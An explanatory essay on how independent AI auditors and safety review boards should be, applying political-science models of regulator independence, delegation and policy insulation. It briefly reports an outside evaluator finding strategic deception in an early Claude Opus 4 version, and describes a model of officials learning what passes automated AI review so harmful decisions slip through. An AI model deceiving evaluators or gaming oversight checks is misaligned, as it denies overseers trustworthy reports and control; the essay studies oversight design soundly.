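# Choosing how independent to make external AI auditors and safety review boards

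## What independence means for an AI oversight body

An AI oversight body is an organisation that checks the work of a company building AI systems. It may be an auditing firm, a research group that tests models, a government agency or a review board with outside members. Most of the interest in such bodies concerns frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines this as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Whoever sets up an oversight body has to decide how independent to make it, meaning how free it will be to reach its own judgement and act on it. Political scientists have studied the same decision for central banks and for the regulators of electricity, telecommunications and medicines. They often describe it as a trade in which a government gives up control of a regulator to make its policy harder for successors to undo,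 and accepts that the regulator may do things it dislikes. The decision is more complicated for AI because the company usually knows far more about its systems than the people checking them.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic contracted Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test an early version for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying it either inside the company or outside. Anthropic printed that advice in the system card, the safety document it published with the model in May 2025. It attributed the deception largely to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it had not yet corrected, and noted that Apollo had instructed the model in most of the tests to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic had no results from the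 same tests on the final version, but it judged from similar tests of its own that the final version behaved roughly like other deployed models, and released it.

Anthropic may well have been right about the final model, but outsiders had to rely on the company's account because nobody had repeated Apollo's tests. Had Anthropic reacted less openly, it might have been able to dismiss the evaluator, cut its funds, close its access to the model or stop its report. It had hired Apollo, supplied the model, published the summary and made the decision to release. A government inspector with the same finding would have less to fear from the company but more from a minister.

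### Three parties and two kinds of independence

The choice involves an oversight body, the company that builds the AI system (the developer), and the government or company that sets up the body and decides how independent it will be (the creator). A company that hires its own evaluator is usually both creator and developer, as Anthropic was in the Opus 4 case. When a parliament sets up an agency, the creator and developer are separate, and either may want to influence the agency's decisions.

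Independence from government and independence from the developer are different things. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) measures them separately because regulated companies have their own incentives and resources for influencing a regulator's decisions. A testing unit inside a ministry may have to do whatever the minister wants, but no AI company can sack its staff. A consultancy working for a developer doesn't answer to ministers, but the developer can let its contract lapse. The ministry's unit may still depend on developers for access, since it needs their goodwill to see a model if it has no legal right to demand one.

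### The levers that set independence

Most statutes on agency independence start with appointment and removal. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) lists the usual devices: fixed terms, boards with several members, a balance of political parties on the board, and a rule that politicians may remove an agency's head only for good cause. For an auditor on contract, renewal matters in the same way, because a company that can decline to rehire an auditor has little need to dismiss one.

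Self-funding may matter more to an agency's independence than protection from removal. Carrigan and Poole report that many observers rank it higher because politicians who vote on an agency's budget can still influence the agency. Fees from the regulated industry reduce that influence. Some observers think the fees also bring the agency closer to the companies that pay them, though Carrigan and Poole found little evidence of this.

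The mandate sets what the body may examine. An evaluator whose contract covers only models about to go on sale can judge them entirely freely and still never see a more capable model that the company uses internally. For roughly this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, information security and how a company makes safety decisions.

Access determines how much the body can find out within its mandate, so a developer can limit the body's conclusions without interfering with them. In 2026 OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests the biological capabilities of models, five business days with its Astra model before release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four. Evaluators often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a standard for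 evaluation conditions that several of them have adopted.

Independence also includes the freedom to publish. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish what they find. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic would keep a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. How freely the evaluators could publish would depend largely on who decides whether a disputed passage can be redacted.

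Few outside bodies can block a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI itself decided to hold back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because of how the model behaved. A body that can't block a release relies on others to act on its findings. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Companies may have fixed some of these faults quietly, so the figure is better evidence of what outsiders can confirm than of what companies did. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings that the researchers could trace, and only one case involved binding action.

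### Kinds of oversight body

A commercial auditor sells its services, normally to the developer. The consulting firm Accenture took on such a role in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would become embedded evaluators, who come from outside the developer but work inside it with continuing access. NPR noted that Accenture also has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses.

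A non-profit evaluator that refuses fees from developers can still depend on them in other ways. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, accepts free computing power from AI companies but no other payment. It has disclosed that this computing power and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship" with the companies.

A government testing institute uses public staff and public money to examine models, but it doesn't necessarily have the power to approve them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has said that the science of evaluations is too young for them to certify that a system is safe.

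A licensing agency does have that power, because a company cannot lawfully sell the product without its permission. The US Food and Drug Administration has this power over medicines.

A company review board gets its powers from the developer's own charter or contract, so the developer it reviews is also the one that created it. Brundage and colleagues consider a company's internal audit department, on its own, too close to the company to give credible assurance. Whether a board with outside members can give more credible assurance depends a good deal on who can rewrite its charter.

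### Scoring independence on paper

Formal independence is the protection that a law or contract gives a body in writing. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, measured it for regulators with an index of 21 questions in five groups, covering the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. Gilardi scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more independence. The overall score is the average of the five group averages, which weights the groups equally, though Gilardi conceded that any weighting would be arbitrary.

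Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in 17 European countries. The mean score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. In 23 cases the score was zero because a ministry did the regulating itself, and without those cases the mean rises to about 0.52. The index can also be used for bodies other than regulators, and Prévost (2019) applied it to national statistical offices.

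A parliament could create an AI Audit Office and declare it independent by statute. The cabinet would appoint its head and board members for six years, renewable once, and could dismiss them only for reasons unrelated to policy. They would have to be independent and could hold no other government post. The office could advise on models but not block them, and the government could overturn its decisions under stated conditions. It would send annual reports to the government and parliament for information only. Developers' fees would fund it and the national accounting office would control its budget, but the Audit Office would decide its own structure and staffing.

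| Group | Points for each answer | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Term 0.80; appointment 0.25; dismissal 0.67; no other post 1.00; renewal 0.50; independence required 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Board | The same rules and points | 0.70 |
| Government and parliament | Independence declared 1.00; report to government 0.67; report to parliament 0.67; overturning of decisions 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Finances and organisation | Fees 1.00; budget control 0.67; structure 1.00; staffing 1.00 | 0.92 |
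| Powers | Advice only 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Whole index** | | **0.60** |

A score of 0.60 is respectable. Gilardi gave the French stock market regulator the same score, and Britain's Food Standards Agency scored only 0.41.

If taxpayers rather than developers fund the office, its score drops to 0.55. An auditor therefore scores as more independent on this index when the companies it audits fund it, because Gilardi designed the index to measure independence from politicians. None of the 21 questions covers who supplies the models, how long testing may last or who controls the report.

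Restoring the fees and making the office the sole regulator of frontier models raises the score to 0.80, close to the top of Gilardi's range, although ministers can pressure its staff exactly as much as before. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, a critique of such indices, lists this confusion of broad powers with independence among their flaws. The index is still useful for comparing how far two draft statutes would protect a body from its creator, but it cannot rank AI auditors by how much anyone should trust them.

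### Why practice departs from the statute

Actual independence is how far a body in practice decides without pressure from its creator or the developer. Gilardi and Maggetti compare formal scores with a measure of actual independence from politicians for 16 European regulators. Their measure draws on signs such as partisan appointments, frequent contact with politicians and the movement of staff between politics and the agency. The line that best fits their data is:

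actual independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

On that line, a regulator whose formal independence rises from 0.50 to 0.60 gains less than 0.04 in practical independence. Even this slope is doubtful, because its standard error (0.43) is larger than the slope, and formal independence accounts for only about 5% of the variation. A sample of sixteen regulators is too small to rule out a real link, but it does suggest that the statute is a poor guide to how independent any single agency is in practice. The German financial regulator and the Swedish competition authority were more independent than their statutes would suggest, while the Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so.

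An agency's independence in practice can differ from its independence in law, partly because no statute can cover all of its dealings with other people. A minister who cannot give an agency orders may take more care over who runs it. Carrigan and Poole point to the movement of staff between agencies, and to the number of people or groups who must consent to any change of policy. A government that needs consent from many of them will struggle to punish an agency, whatever the law allows. Gilardi and Maggetti also find that older agencies tend to be more independent of politicians, and that those most active in European networks of regulators are more independent of industry, since they can get expertise from one another. Most specialist AI evaluators are a few years old, and the companies they test hold much of the information they need.

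Independence also depends on personal ties, which an index based on statutes would not measure. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, but disclosing them at least lets readers allow for them.

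Actual independence doesn't guarantee good work either. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop describe the usual case for independent agencies as a chain from formal independence to actual independence, then to policy decisions and outcomes. The later steps can fail even when an agency is independent in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti count Britain's Financial Services Authority as independent both formally and in practice. It had more than 2,500 staff and wide powers, but critics still blamed it for light-touch supervision before the 2008 financial crisis.

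### What the creator gains and risks

Private information is what the developer knows about a system or its risks that others cannot observe. In the Opus 4 case, it included how far later training had changed the model. A body that must get such facts from the developer is open to capture, meaning that its decisions may shift towards the developer's interests. This can happen without bribery, and Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called Amodei's arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

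Overreach is the use of an oversight body's powers beyond, or against, what its creator wanted. For example, an audit office set up to check whether models help people make biological weapons might start delaying models over their political opinions. A creator who worries about overreach can keep an override, a power to set aside the body's decisions that carries some burden, such as having to defend the move in parliament. The creator can also give the body less insulation, meaning fewer of the legal and financial arrangements that stop the creator from steering it. But creators often want insulation because it also restrains their successors. This increases durability, the likelihood that a policy will survive a change of government or company leadership.

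## How independence protects a policy from the next government

Political uncertainty is the chance that the people who set up an agency will lose power to opponents who want something different from it. The political scientist Terry Moe used it to explain why so many American agencies have structures that seem to hinder their own work. In his account, quoted at length in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001), a group that controls the government can give a new agency whatever structure it likes, but it doesn't own the agency. If its opponents win the next election, they will have every legal right to redirect or weaken the agency. A group that expects to lose therefore protects its agency while it is still in power.

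An agency's creator can write its duties and procedures into law in great detail, hire professionals who will guard their own autonomy, or give the courts a larger role and politicians a smaller one. These measures restrict the creator as well as its successors. If a government wrote a list of required safety tests into the statute of an AI testing agency, a hostile successor could not quietly drop the tests, but the agency also could not quickly replace them when models changed. Moe thought that creators knowingly accept these drawbacks, and that the drawbacks are one reason public agencies often work badly.

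### When insulation pays

A simplified calculation shows the creator's trade-off. Suppose a policy is worth 1 to its creator in each period when it runs at full strength, and nothing in periods when opponents have shelved it. The creator is in power now and will hold power in each later period with probability g. The creator values each period at 0.9 times the one before. Insulation keeps the policy running for good, whoever governs, but reduces its effectiveness by a fraction c.

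value with insulation = (1 − c) / 0.1

value without insulation = 1 + 9g

Without insulation, the creator gets 1 now and expects g in each later period, where g is its chance of holding power then. The later periods have a combined weight of 9, so the total is 1 + 9g. If insulation makes the policy a fifth less effective (c = 0.2), the insulated policy is worth 8. A creator with a 30% chance of holding power should therefore insulate, since it would get only 3.7 otherwise, but one with an 80% chance should not, since it would get 8.2 without insulation.

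In general, insulating a policy is worthwhile when c is less than 0.9 × (1 − g). The first creator would give up to 63% of the policy's effectiveness to protect it, and the second would give up to 18%. But the calculation leaves out the opponents, who have their own policies and may retaliate or reach an agreement.

### De Figueiredo's two games

De Figueiredo models the opponents with two repeated games. In the first, neither side can insulate its programme from the other. In each period, side A is in power with probability γ, and otherwise side B is. The side in power runs its own programme and decides whether to scrap the other side's. If only one programme is running, its owner gets 1 and the other side gets 0. If both are running, each side gets β, a number between 0 and 1. Each side leaves the other's programme alone as long as the other has always done the same. After a single breach,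 it scraps the other's programme at every opportunity.

Suppose A is in power and is considering scrapping B's programme. With a discount factor of 0.9, scrapping it is worth 1 + 9γ to A, as in the simple calculation, while lasting mutual tolerance is worth 10β. A therefore holds back only if β is greater than 0.1 + 0.9γ. B faces the same condition with its own chance of power in place of γ, so the truce depends on the stronger side, which has less to fear from breaking it. β has to exceed 0.82 if the odds of holding power are 80 to 20, and 0.55 if they are even.

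In this model, the two sides cooperate most easily when either could win the next election, whereas Moe expected uncertainty to encourage sabotage. But β must always exceed 0.5, so sharing has to create some extra value, perhaps because policies work better when governments don't keep reversing them or because the two sides care about different things. The truce depends on both sides getting a fair share of time in power, not on unpredictability itself. If the sides simply took turns in office, the required β would drop slightly, to 0.53, because a side that broke the truce would know it faced punishment in the next period.

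The second game lets a side insulate its programme when it takes power for the first time. An insulated programme survives permanently but yields only a fraction of its normal benefit. De Figueiredo calculates how large that fraction must be for each side to choose insulation, given what the other side does. The table applies those formulas with a discount factor of 0.9 and a β of 0.5, so that sharing creates no extra value.

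| Effectiveness lost through insulation | Who insulates at odds of 80 to 20 | Who insulates at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Under 14% | Both sides | Both sides |
| 14% to 29% | Weaker side only | Both sides |
| 29% to 41% | Weaker side only | Both or neither |
| 41% to 56% | Weaker side only | Neither |
| Over 56% | Neither | Neither |

The stronger side gains little from insulating its policies, because it will soon return to office and would lose part of their benefit whenever it governs. The weaker side loses part of the benefit in its few periods in power but gains steadily from the protection in all the others. When both sides are equally likely to hold power, neither insulates its policies unless the other does. Across the middle range of odds, each side does best by copying the other.

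Which game applies depends on how many veto points a country has, meaning places in the lawmaking process where somebody can block a change. The United States has many, but a two-party parliamentary system has few, so a new majority there can repeal an agency's protection along with its policy, as in the first game. The main result of the journal version, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2002), is that with few veto points groups cooperate most when uncertainty is greatest, while with many veto points only electorally weak groups insulate their policies. De Figueiredo concludes that insulation needs rare conditions, so electoral competition can't be a main cause of ineffective agencies. The table shows, however, that electorally strong groups also insulate when they give up very little by doing so.

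Veto points favour the stronger side even without insulation. Suppose sides A and B compete for the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and a policy changes only when the opposing side wins all three. If A has an independent 70% chance of winning each, A's policy has a 97% chance of surviving the next election if it is in force, while B's would have only a 66% chance.

De Figueiredo offers two American cases. When Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927, the broadcasters and almost everyone else with an interest in radio wanted regulation, and nobody expected its opponents to take over. Congress gave the commission wide discretion and required little more than that it serve the public interest. Tariffs, by contrast, divided the parties. The Democrats wanted them low, and the Republicans, who controlled both chambers in 18 of the 30 Congresses from 1871 to 1931, wanted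 them high and kept reversing Democratic cuts. In 1934 the Democrats handed control of tariffs to the president, expecting that presidents of either party would favour freer trade more than Congress did. As the model predicts, only the weaker party gave up control to protect its policy.

Moe's best-known examples also fit the model. Environmentalists and consumer groups, who usually had little power, shaped the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission during brief periods of influence. De Figueiredo argues that Moe mistook the behaviour of weak groups for that of everyone who creates an agency. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "uncertainty". De Figueiredo treats it as greatest at even odds, but some of Moe's writing suggests that it means a low chance of winning, and under that definition the model supports Moe. The model implies that an AI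 oversight body will get its strongest protection from a government that expects a long period in opposition.

### Do governments at risk insulate more?

Gilardi tested this on the formal independence scores of European regulators in seven sectors: telecommunications, electricity, financial markets, competition, pharmaceuticals, food safety and the environment. For each country, Gilardi calculated a replacement risk, which is high when governments are short-lived and their successors come from different parties. If de Figueiredo is right, independence should rise with this risk but fall again when turnover is so fast that a party ousted today can expect to return soon. An independent regulator would then constrain that party as much as its rivals.

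The scores follow that pattern. As replacement risk increases, predicted independence in Gilardi's simplest model rises by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, then falls by about 0.06. The rise is much better established than the fall, which becomes statistically unstable under two of the three available measures of veto points. Gilardi also had to use each country's average risk from 1960 to 2000 instead of its risk when it created the regulator.

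Gilardi's results also suggest a second reason governments make regulators independent, which is to attract investment. In the same model, regulators of telecommunications and electricity score about 0.32 higher on independence than regulators of medicines, food and the environment. Companies that build networks and power stations can't take their money back out if a government changes the rules, so governments that want their investment have a reason to give up control of those rules. An AI safety regulator is more like a medicines agency in this respect, so the government creating it would feel less of that pressure.

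In these data, countries with more veto points give their agencies less formal independence, other things equal. Gilardi infers that veto points substitute for independence, because a policy that is hard to change needs less protection. Studies of central banks have instead found that independence is worth little unless veto points stop the next government from revoking it, and Gilardi could not explain the difference. It is also unclear why governments in parliamentary countries grant independence, since they would seem to gain little if a new majority can repeal it as easily as the agency's policy.

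*Biased politicians and independent agencies* (Pond, 2021) suggests that an agency's independence may come more from voters' suspicion of politicians than from its legal design. In the paper's model, politicians can reform an agency by ordinary legislation, but voters can't tell a good reform from a bad one. Voters do know that politicians are often biased on the issue, as when a government wants lower interest rates before an election. They therefore assume that any reform serves the politicians and punish them for it, so politicians leave the agency alone. The same suspicion would also deter useful reforms, which is a drawback for a body whose methods need frequent updating. And it protects an agency only if voters notice what happens to it. They probably notice changes to a central bank, but an AI testing institute is much less well known.

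### Whether the protection lasts

The calculations so far have assumed that insulation lasts forever. If it is likely to fail, only creators with a low chance of holding power gain from it. Suppose insulation has an even chance of surviving each later period, and that once it is gone the policy runs at full strength but only while its creator governs. With c still at 0.2, a creator with a 30% chance of power gets about 3.9 with insulation and 3.7 without it. A creator with a 60% chance would get 8 with permanent insulation and 6.4 with none, but does slightly worse with this temporary insulation than with none.

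Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, compared the lifespans of US agencies with and without five kinds of protection from the president. The data cover 423 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 250 no longer existed, and half of all the agencies had lasted ten years or less. Lewis held constant factors such as each agency's function and whether different parties controlled Congress and the White House when it was created.

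All five features were associated with longer survival, though to very different degrees. An agency that bypassed the White House's budget review had about a 60% chance of surviving for fifty years, compared with 20% for others. Agencies whose heads served fixed terms had a 35% chance, compared with 25% for others, but this was the least certain of the five estimates. Agencies that had to balance the political parties on their boards were more than twice as likely as others to last fifty years. Agencies created by statute had a chance of survival 20 to 30 percentage points higher than those created by executive order.

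An agency's risk of termination still rose by 65% when a new party took the White House, even after Lewis accounted for the agency's protections. The risk was also about 60% higher when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. This is roughly what an agency's creators would fear under Moe's theory, but it raises the question of why a new majority doesn't simply repeal the protections.

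Lewis's answer is that Congress often doesn't want to. An agency outside the president's control tends to stay close to what the middle of Congress wants, which changes more slowly than the party in the White House. Lewis assumed this link, because no measure of policy covered all the agencies. He also had no direct measure of each agency's support among the people it served. Powerful supporters may both win an agency more protection and help it survive, in which case the survival gaps overstate the effect of the protection.

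Fixed terms may matter so little because a president can fill posts as they fall vacant. Lewis cites research finding that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments. An agency can also survive while its policy changes completely. Because Lewis counted organisations, an agency that turned against its founders' purpose would still count as surviving.

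### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of statutory protection

The United States has since lost much of one classic protection, the rule that a president may dismiss certain officials only for good cause. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them instead that keeping them on would not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional.

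The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to fire at will anyone who exercises it. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies on behalf of the United States, and the majority counted all three as executive. The judgment overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the FTC.

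According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), similar protections at dozens of other agencies now look vulnerable. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the justices upheld protection for its governors on the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, reasoning that the bank belongs to a distinct historical tradition. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls that ruling narrow because it faulted the administration for not letting a governor argue her case before dismissing her.

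Congress can still protect the head of a body that exercises no executive power from being dismissed at will by the president. The Supreme Court pointed to an older distinction between taking someone to court and gathering information to help Congress make laws. An AI office that only tested models and reported to Congress would probably have a good claim to protection. An agency that licensed models would be applying the law to private companies, so the president could very likely dismiss its head at will.

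Other protections remain. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or require a supermajority so that at least one member from the minority party must agree. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees. These protections make it harder for a president to use an agency against its original purpose, but they also make it easier to paralyse the agency by leaving seats empty. The ruling didn't affect creation by statute or exemption from budget review. In Lewis's data, both were associated with larger gains in agency survival than fixed terms were. But the agencies he studied operated under the old rule, and an exemption from budget review may protect an agency less when the president can dismiss whoever prepares the budget.

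The decision also exposes a risk that the games leave out. A creator who gives a body strong powers because it will be independent may end up giving those powers to the next president. In earlier cases the Supreme Court struck out only the invalid removal clause, so the agency kept its powers and the president gained control of them. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers without the protection, and that it might now need a veto-proof majority to take them back.

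### Two institutes without a statute

The British and American AI testing institutes never had statutory protection. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of a government department. At about the same time, the US Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the federal standards agency, after an executive order from President Biden. Congress considered bills in 2024 that would have given the American institute a basis in law, but passed none of them.

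Labour won the British election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious risks that affect security, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The American institute faced a sharper change of government. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept testing models under voluntary agreements with developers, but its new duties included assessing foreign rivals' systems and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

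Both organisations outlived the governments that created them, and they would probably count as survivors under Lewis's method, which did not treat a change of name as a termination. Their purposes were less durable, since ministers could rewrite them by announcement. The British case looks a little like the truce in de Figueiredo's first game, in which one party spares the other's programme, but Labour may just as well have agreed with most of what the institute did. A useful body can evidently survive without a statute for a time, but two institutes over a few years are little evidence of how one would fare under a government that wanted it gone. In the American case, veto points would have protected a statute, but they also make it hard to pass one.

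### When the successor exploits the safeguards

Moe's list of protections includes detailed rules and fixed procedures, which are meant to hold a successor to the policy's original purpose. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models one way they can instead help a successor depart from it. The paper examines governments' own use of AI to make administrative decisions, where the danger is a successor who wants to escape democratic constraints while appearing to obey the law.

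AI systems make uncertain judgments, so an administration that uses them needs standard checks to show that its decisions are lawful. Peterson calls the boundary between actions that pass these checks and actions that raise a flag the "alignment surface". A stable boundary helps courts and auditors spot violations, but it also helps officials learn what will pass. A leader who wanted to turn a regulator against political opponents would once have had to persuade many civil servants to bend the rules in the same direction, and some might have refused or talked to the press. With an automated review system, the leader's staff can redraft a decision until it passes.

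The model runs in three stages. A government first sets safeguards, then adopts AI-assisted procedures under pressure to modernise, and finally hands them to a successor, who may be an autocrat. Let x be the scale on which the administration uses the procedures and s the degree to which it has standardised them. The probability that an autocratic successor finds a damaging action that passes review is:

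p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η × x × s))

Here μ₀ is the risk without standardised procedures, and η is the extra risk that scale and standardisation create together. Stronger safeguards reduce both. With invented values of μ₀ = 0.1 and η = 1, the risk passes 30% at a scale x of about 0.51 when standardisation is 0.5, and at 0.32 when standardisation is 0.8.

Standardisation also deters open lawbreaking, and the first round of rules and records makes blatant abuse much harder. On Peterson's assumptions, later rounds add less deterrence but keep making the boundary easier to learn. Past a certain point, further standardisation raises the total risk, and that point comes sooner when the administration uses the procedures widely. Peterson also argues that a temporary push to modernise can leave lasting exposure, because later democratic governments may undo only part of what they inherit.

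Peterson offers no data, and the result depends on how quickly insiders learn from repeated attempts. Peterson's model does not cover oversight of AI developers, although a similar problem could arise there. If an oversight office ran every AI model through a fixed and largely automated set of checks, a government that wanted to favour one company could learn how to word an approval so that it passed, and could cite the office's good reputation to defend the result.

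According to Peterson, standard criteria that insiders can practise on add to the danger, but records that outsiders can inspect do not. The model's safeguards limit how many versions of a decision officials can submit, separate the people who run the review from those who act on its results, and let courts or other challengers reverse a harmful decision quickly. A government worried about its successors could write safeguards like these into an oversight body's founding law and let the body revise the tests.

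## How an independent body can overreach, and what restrains it

A body that can revise its own tests can revise them in ways its creator would not have chosen. Economists and political scientists study this risk with delegation models, in which a creator either makes a decision itself or hands it to a better-informed body whose aims differ somewhat from its own. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, trace these models to work by Bengt Holmström in 1984. In the basic model, the body's expertise justifies some overreach, and the creator has to work out how much to accept.

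### When delegation pays

Suppose a government must decide how strict to be with each new AI model. The right level depends on how dangerous the model is, which the government can't tell, so it treats every model as average and makes errors with a variance of s². An expert office can see how dangerous each model is, but it always chooses to be stricter than the government would like by an amount b, its bias. If the government's loss is the square of the distance from the right level, it loses s² on average by deciding alone and b² by letting the office decide. Delegation therefore pays when:

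b² < s²

With s = 0.5, the government loses 0.25 by deciding alone. It would lose 0.09 by delegating to an office with a bias of 0.3, so it should delegate. It would lose 0.36 by delegating to an office with a bias of 0.6, so it should keep the decision.

An unpredictable bias is worse than a steady one with the same average. If the office's next head is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.6, the average bias is still 0.3, but the expected loss doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. This is because the loss is the square of the bias, which builds in an aversion to risk. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) show in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion.

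The inequality assumes that the office is better informed than the government. An office that knew no more would make the same errors and add its own bias. Officials also need a reason to become experts. In Gailmard and Patty's (2007) formal model, officials who care about policy invest in learning about it if civil service protection makes their jobs secure and they have some influence over the result. A creator that leaves its office no room for bias may therefore get a less expert one.

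### An override that costs something

Delegation can be partial. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that hands monetary policy to a central bank but can override it by accepting a penalty, k. The government tolerates any deviation whose square is below k, so if k is 0.16, it tolerates deviations of up to 0.4.

An AI office with a bias of 0.3 could then do as it liked. An office with a bias of 0.6 would stop 0.4 from the right level, because going further would provoke an override. The government would lose 0.16, which is less than the 0.25 it loses by deciding alone, so an office too biased for full independence would still be worth having. This works only if the government can tell, once the office has explained its decision, how far that decision is from the right level.

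In this approach k measures independence, as Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998) note in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*. When k is zero the government decides everything, and when k is high enough the central bank does. In the model the government never uses its override, because the bank always concedes just enough to avoid it. A government that has never overruled its AI office may therefore still have a lot of influence over it.

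Even a creator that can see the right answer has reason to make its independent body hard to override, because it may be tempted to act against that answer. For example, a government may promise low inflation and then let prices rise before an election to create jobs. Employers and workers expect this and set wages accordingly, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. A central bank that dislikes inflation more than the government does can prevent this, but it also responds too weakly to severe economic shocks. If the government can override the bank, but only with difficulty, the bank is left alone in normal times and has to give way in extreme ones.

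Governments could be similarly tempted to promise strict AI testing and then waive it for popular products. Suppose an office is 0.3 stricter than ministers would like in nine cases out of ten, and 1.0 stricter in the tenth, when an emergency makes a new model unusually valuable. Suppose also that if ministers could overrule the office freely, developers would expect waivers and spend less on safety, causing a loss of 0.20 per case.

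| Arrangement | Loss in an ordinary case | Loss in an emergency | Loss from weaker incentives | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free override (k = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Costly override (k = 0.16) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.10 |
| No override | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.18 |

The costly override does best because it gives up little in ordinary cases and avoids the worst of the emergency. These invented figures assume that developers stay careful as long as ministers leave ordinary decisions alone. If k fell below 0.09, ministers would start to interfere in ordinary cases too, and the benefit would disappear.

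More independence can also have the same effect as more bias. In Eijffinger and Hoeberichts's model, γ is the weight of the central bank's view in the final policy, and ε is the extra importance the bank attaches to inflation. Only the product γ × ε affects the policy, so a bank with a γ of one half and an ε of 2 produces the same policy as a fully independent bank with an ε of 1. By the same logic, a government could get similar decisions from a weak AI office with a very strict head and from a strong office with a moderate one.

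In Eijffinger and Hoeberichts's model, larger economic shocks reduce the best value of γ × ε, the office's independence multiplied by the gap between its aims and its creator's, because flexibility becomes more valuable. AI produces frequent surprises, so this reasoning suggests making the office easier to override or choosing one whose aims are close to its creator's. But the evidence from central banks is weak. When Eijffinger and Hoeberichts tested four possible influences on the best arrangement in 19 industrial countries, the size of the shocks was not statistically significant, and only one of the other three was.

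Some economists once doubted that such independence could exist. Kenneth Rogoff, who in 1985 proposed appointing inflation-averse central bankers, recalls referees objecting that a government could strip away a bank's independence whenever it liked. The standard reply now is that the obstacles to doing so can be enough to deter a government. For an AI office, those obstacles would include the parliamentary time and public embarrassment of removing its independence.

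### Statutes that go stale

A creator may even accept a biased body that knows no more than the creator does. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, start from the problem of drift, their term for how a fixed statute's effects change as the world changes. AI law is prone to this. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many legal thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier, because those models relied on extra training that the drafters hadn't foreseen. Thresholds can also become too broad when small firms can build what used to be frontier models.

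In one of Callander and Krehbiel's examples, any new law needs the votes of two legislators. If the scale measures strictness towards AI developers, one legislator wants 0 and the other wants 2. The existing statute produces 1.5 now, and drift will move the result to 1 or 2 in the next period, with equal probability. An agency with full discretion would hold the result at its own preferred level, a, in both periods.

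Under the old statute, the stricter legislator loses 0.25 now and expects to lose 0.5 later, for a total of 0.75. Under an agency that wants level a, this legislator would lose 2 × (2 − a)², so any agency with a above 1.39 is an improvement. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.54 for the more lenient legislator. Both will therefore agree to delegate to an agency that wants 1.4, although the stricter one would veto a statute that set the level at 1.4.

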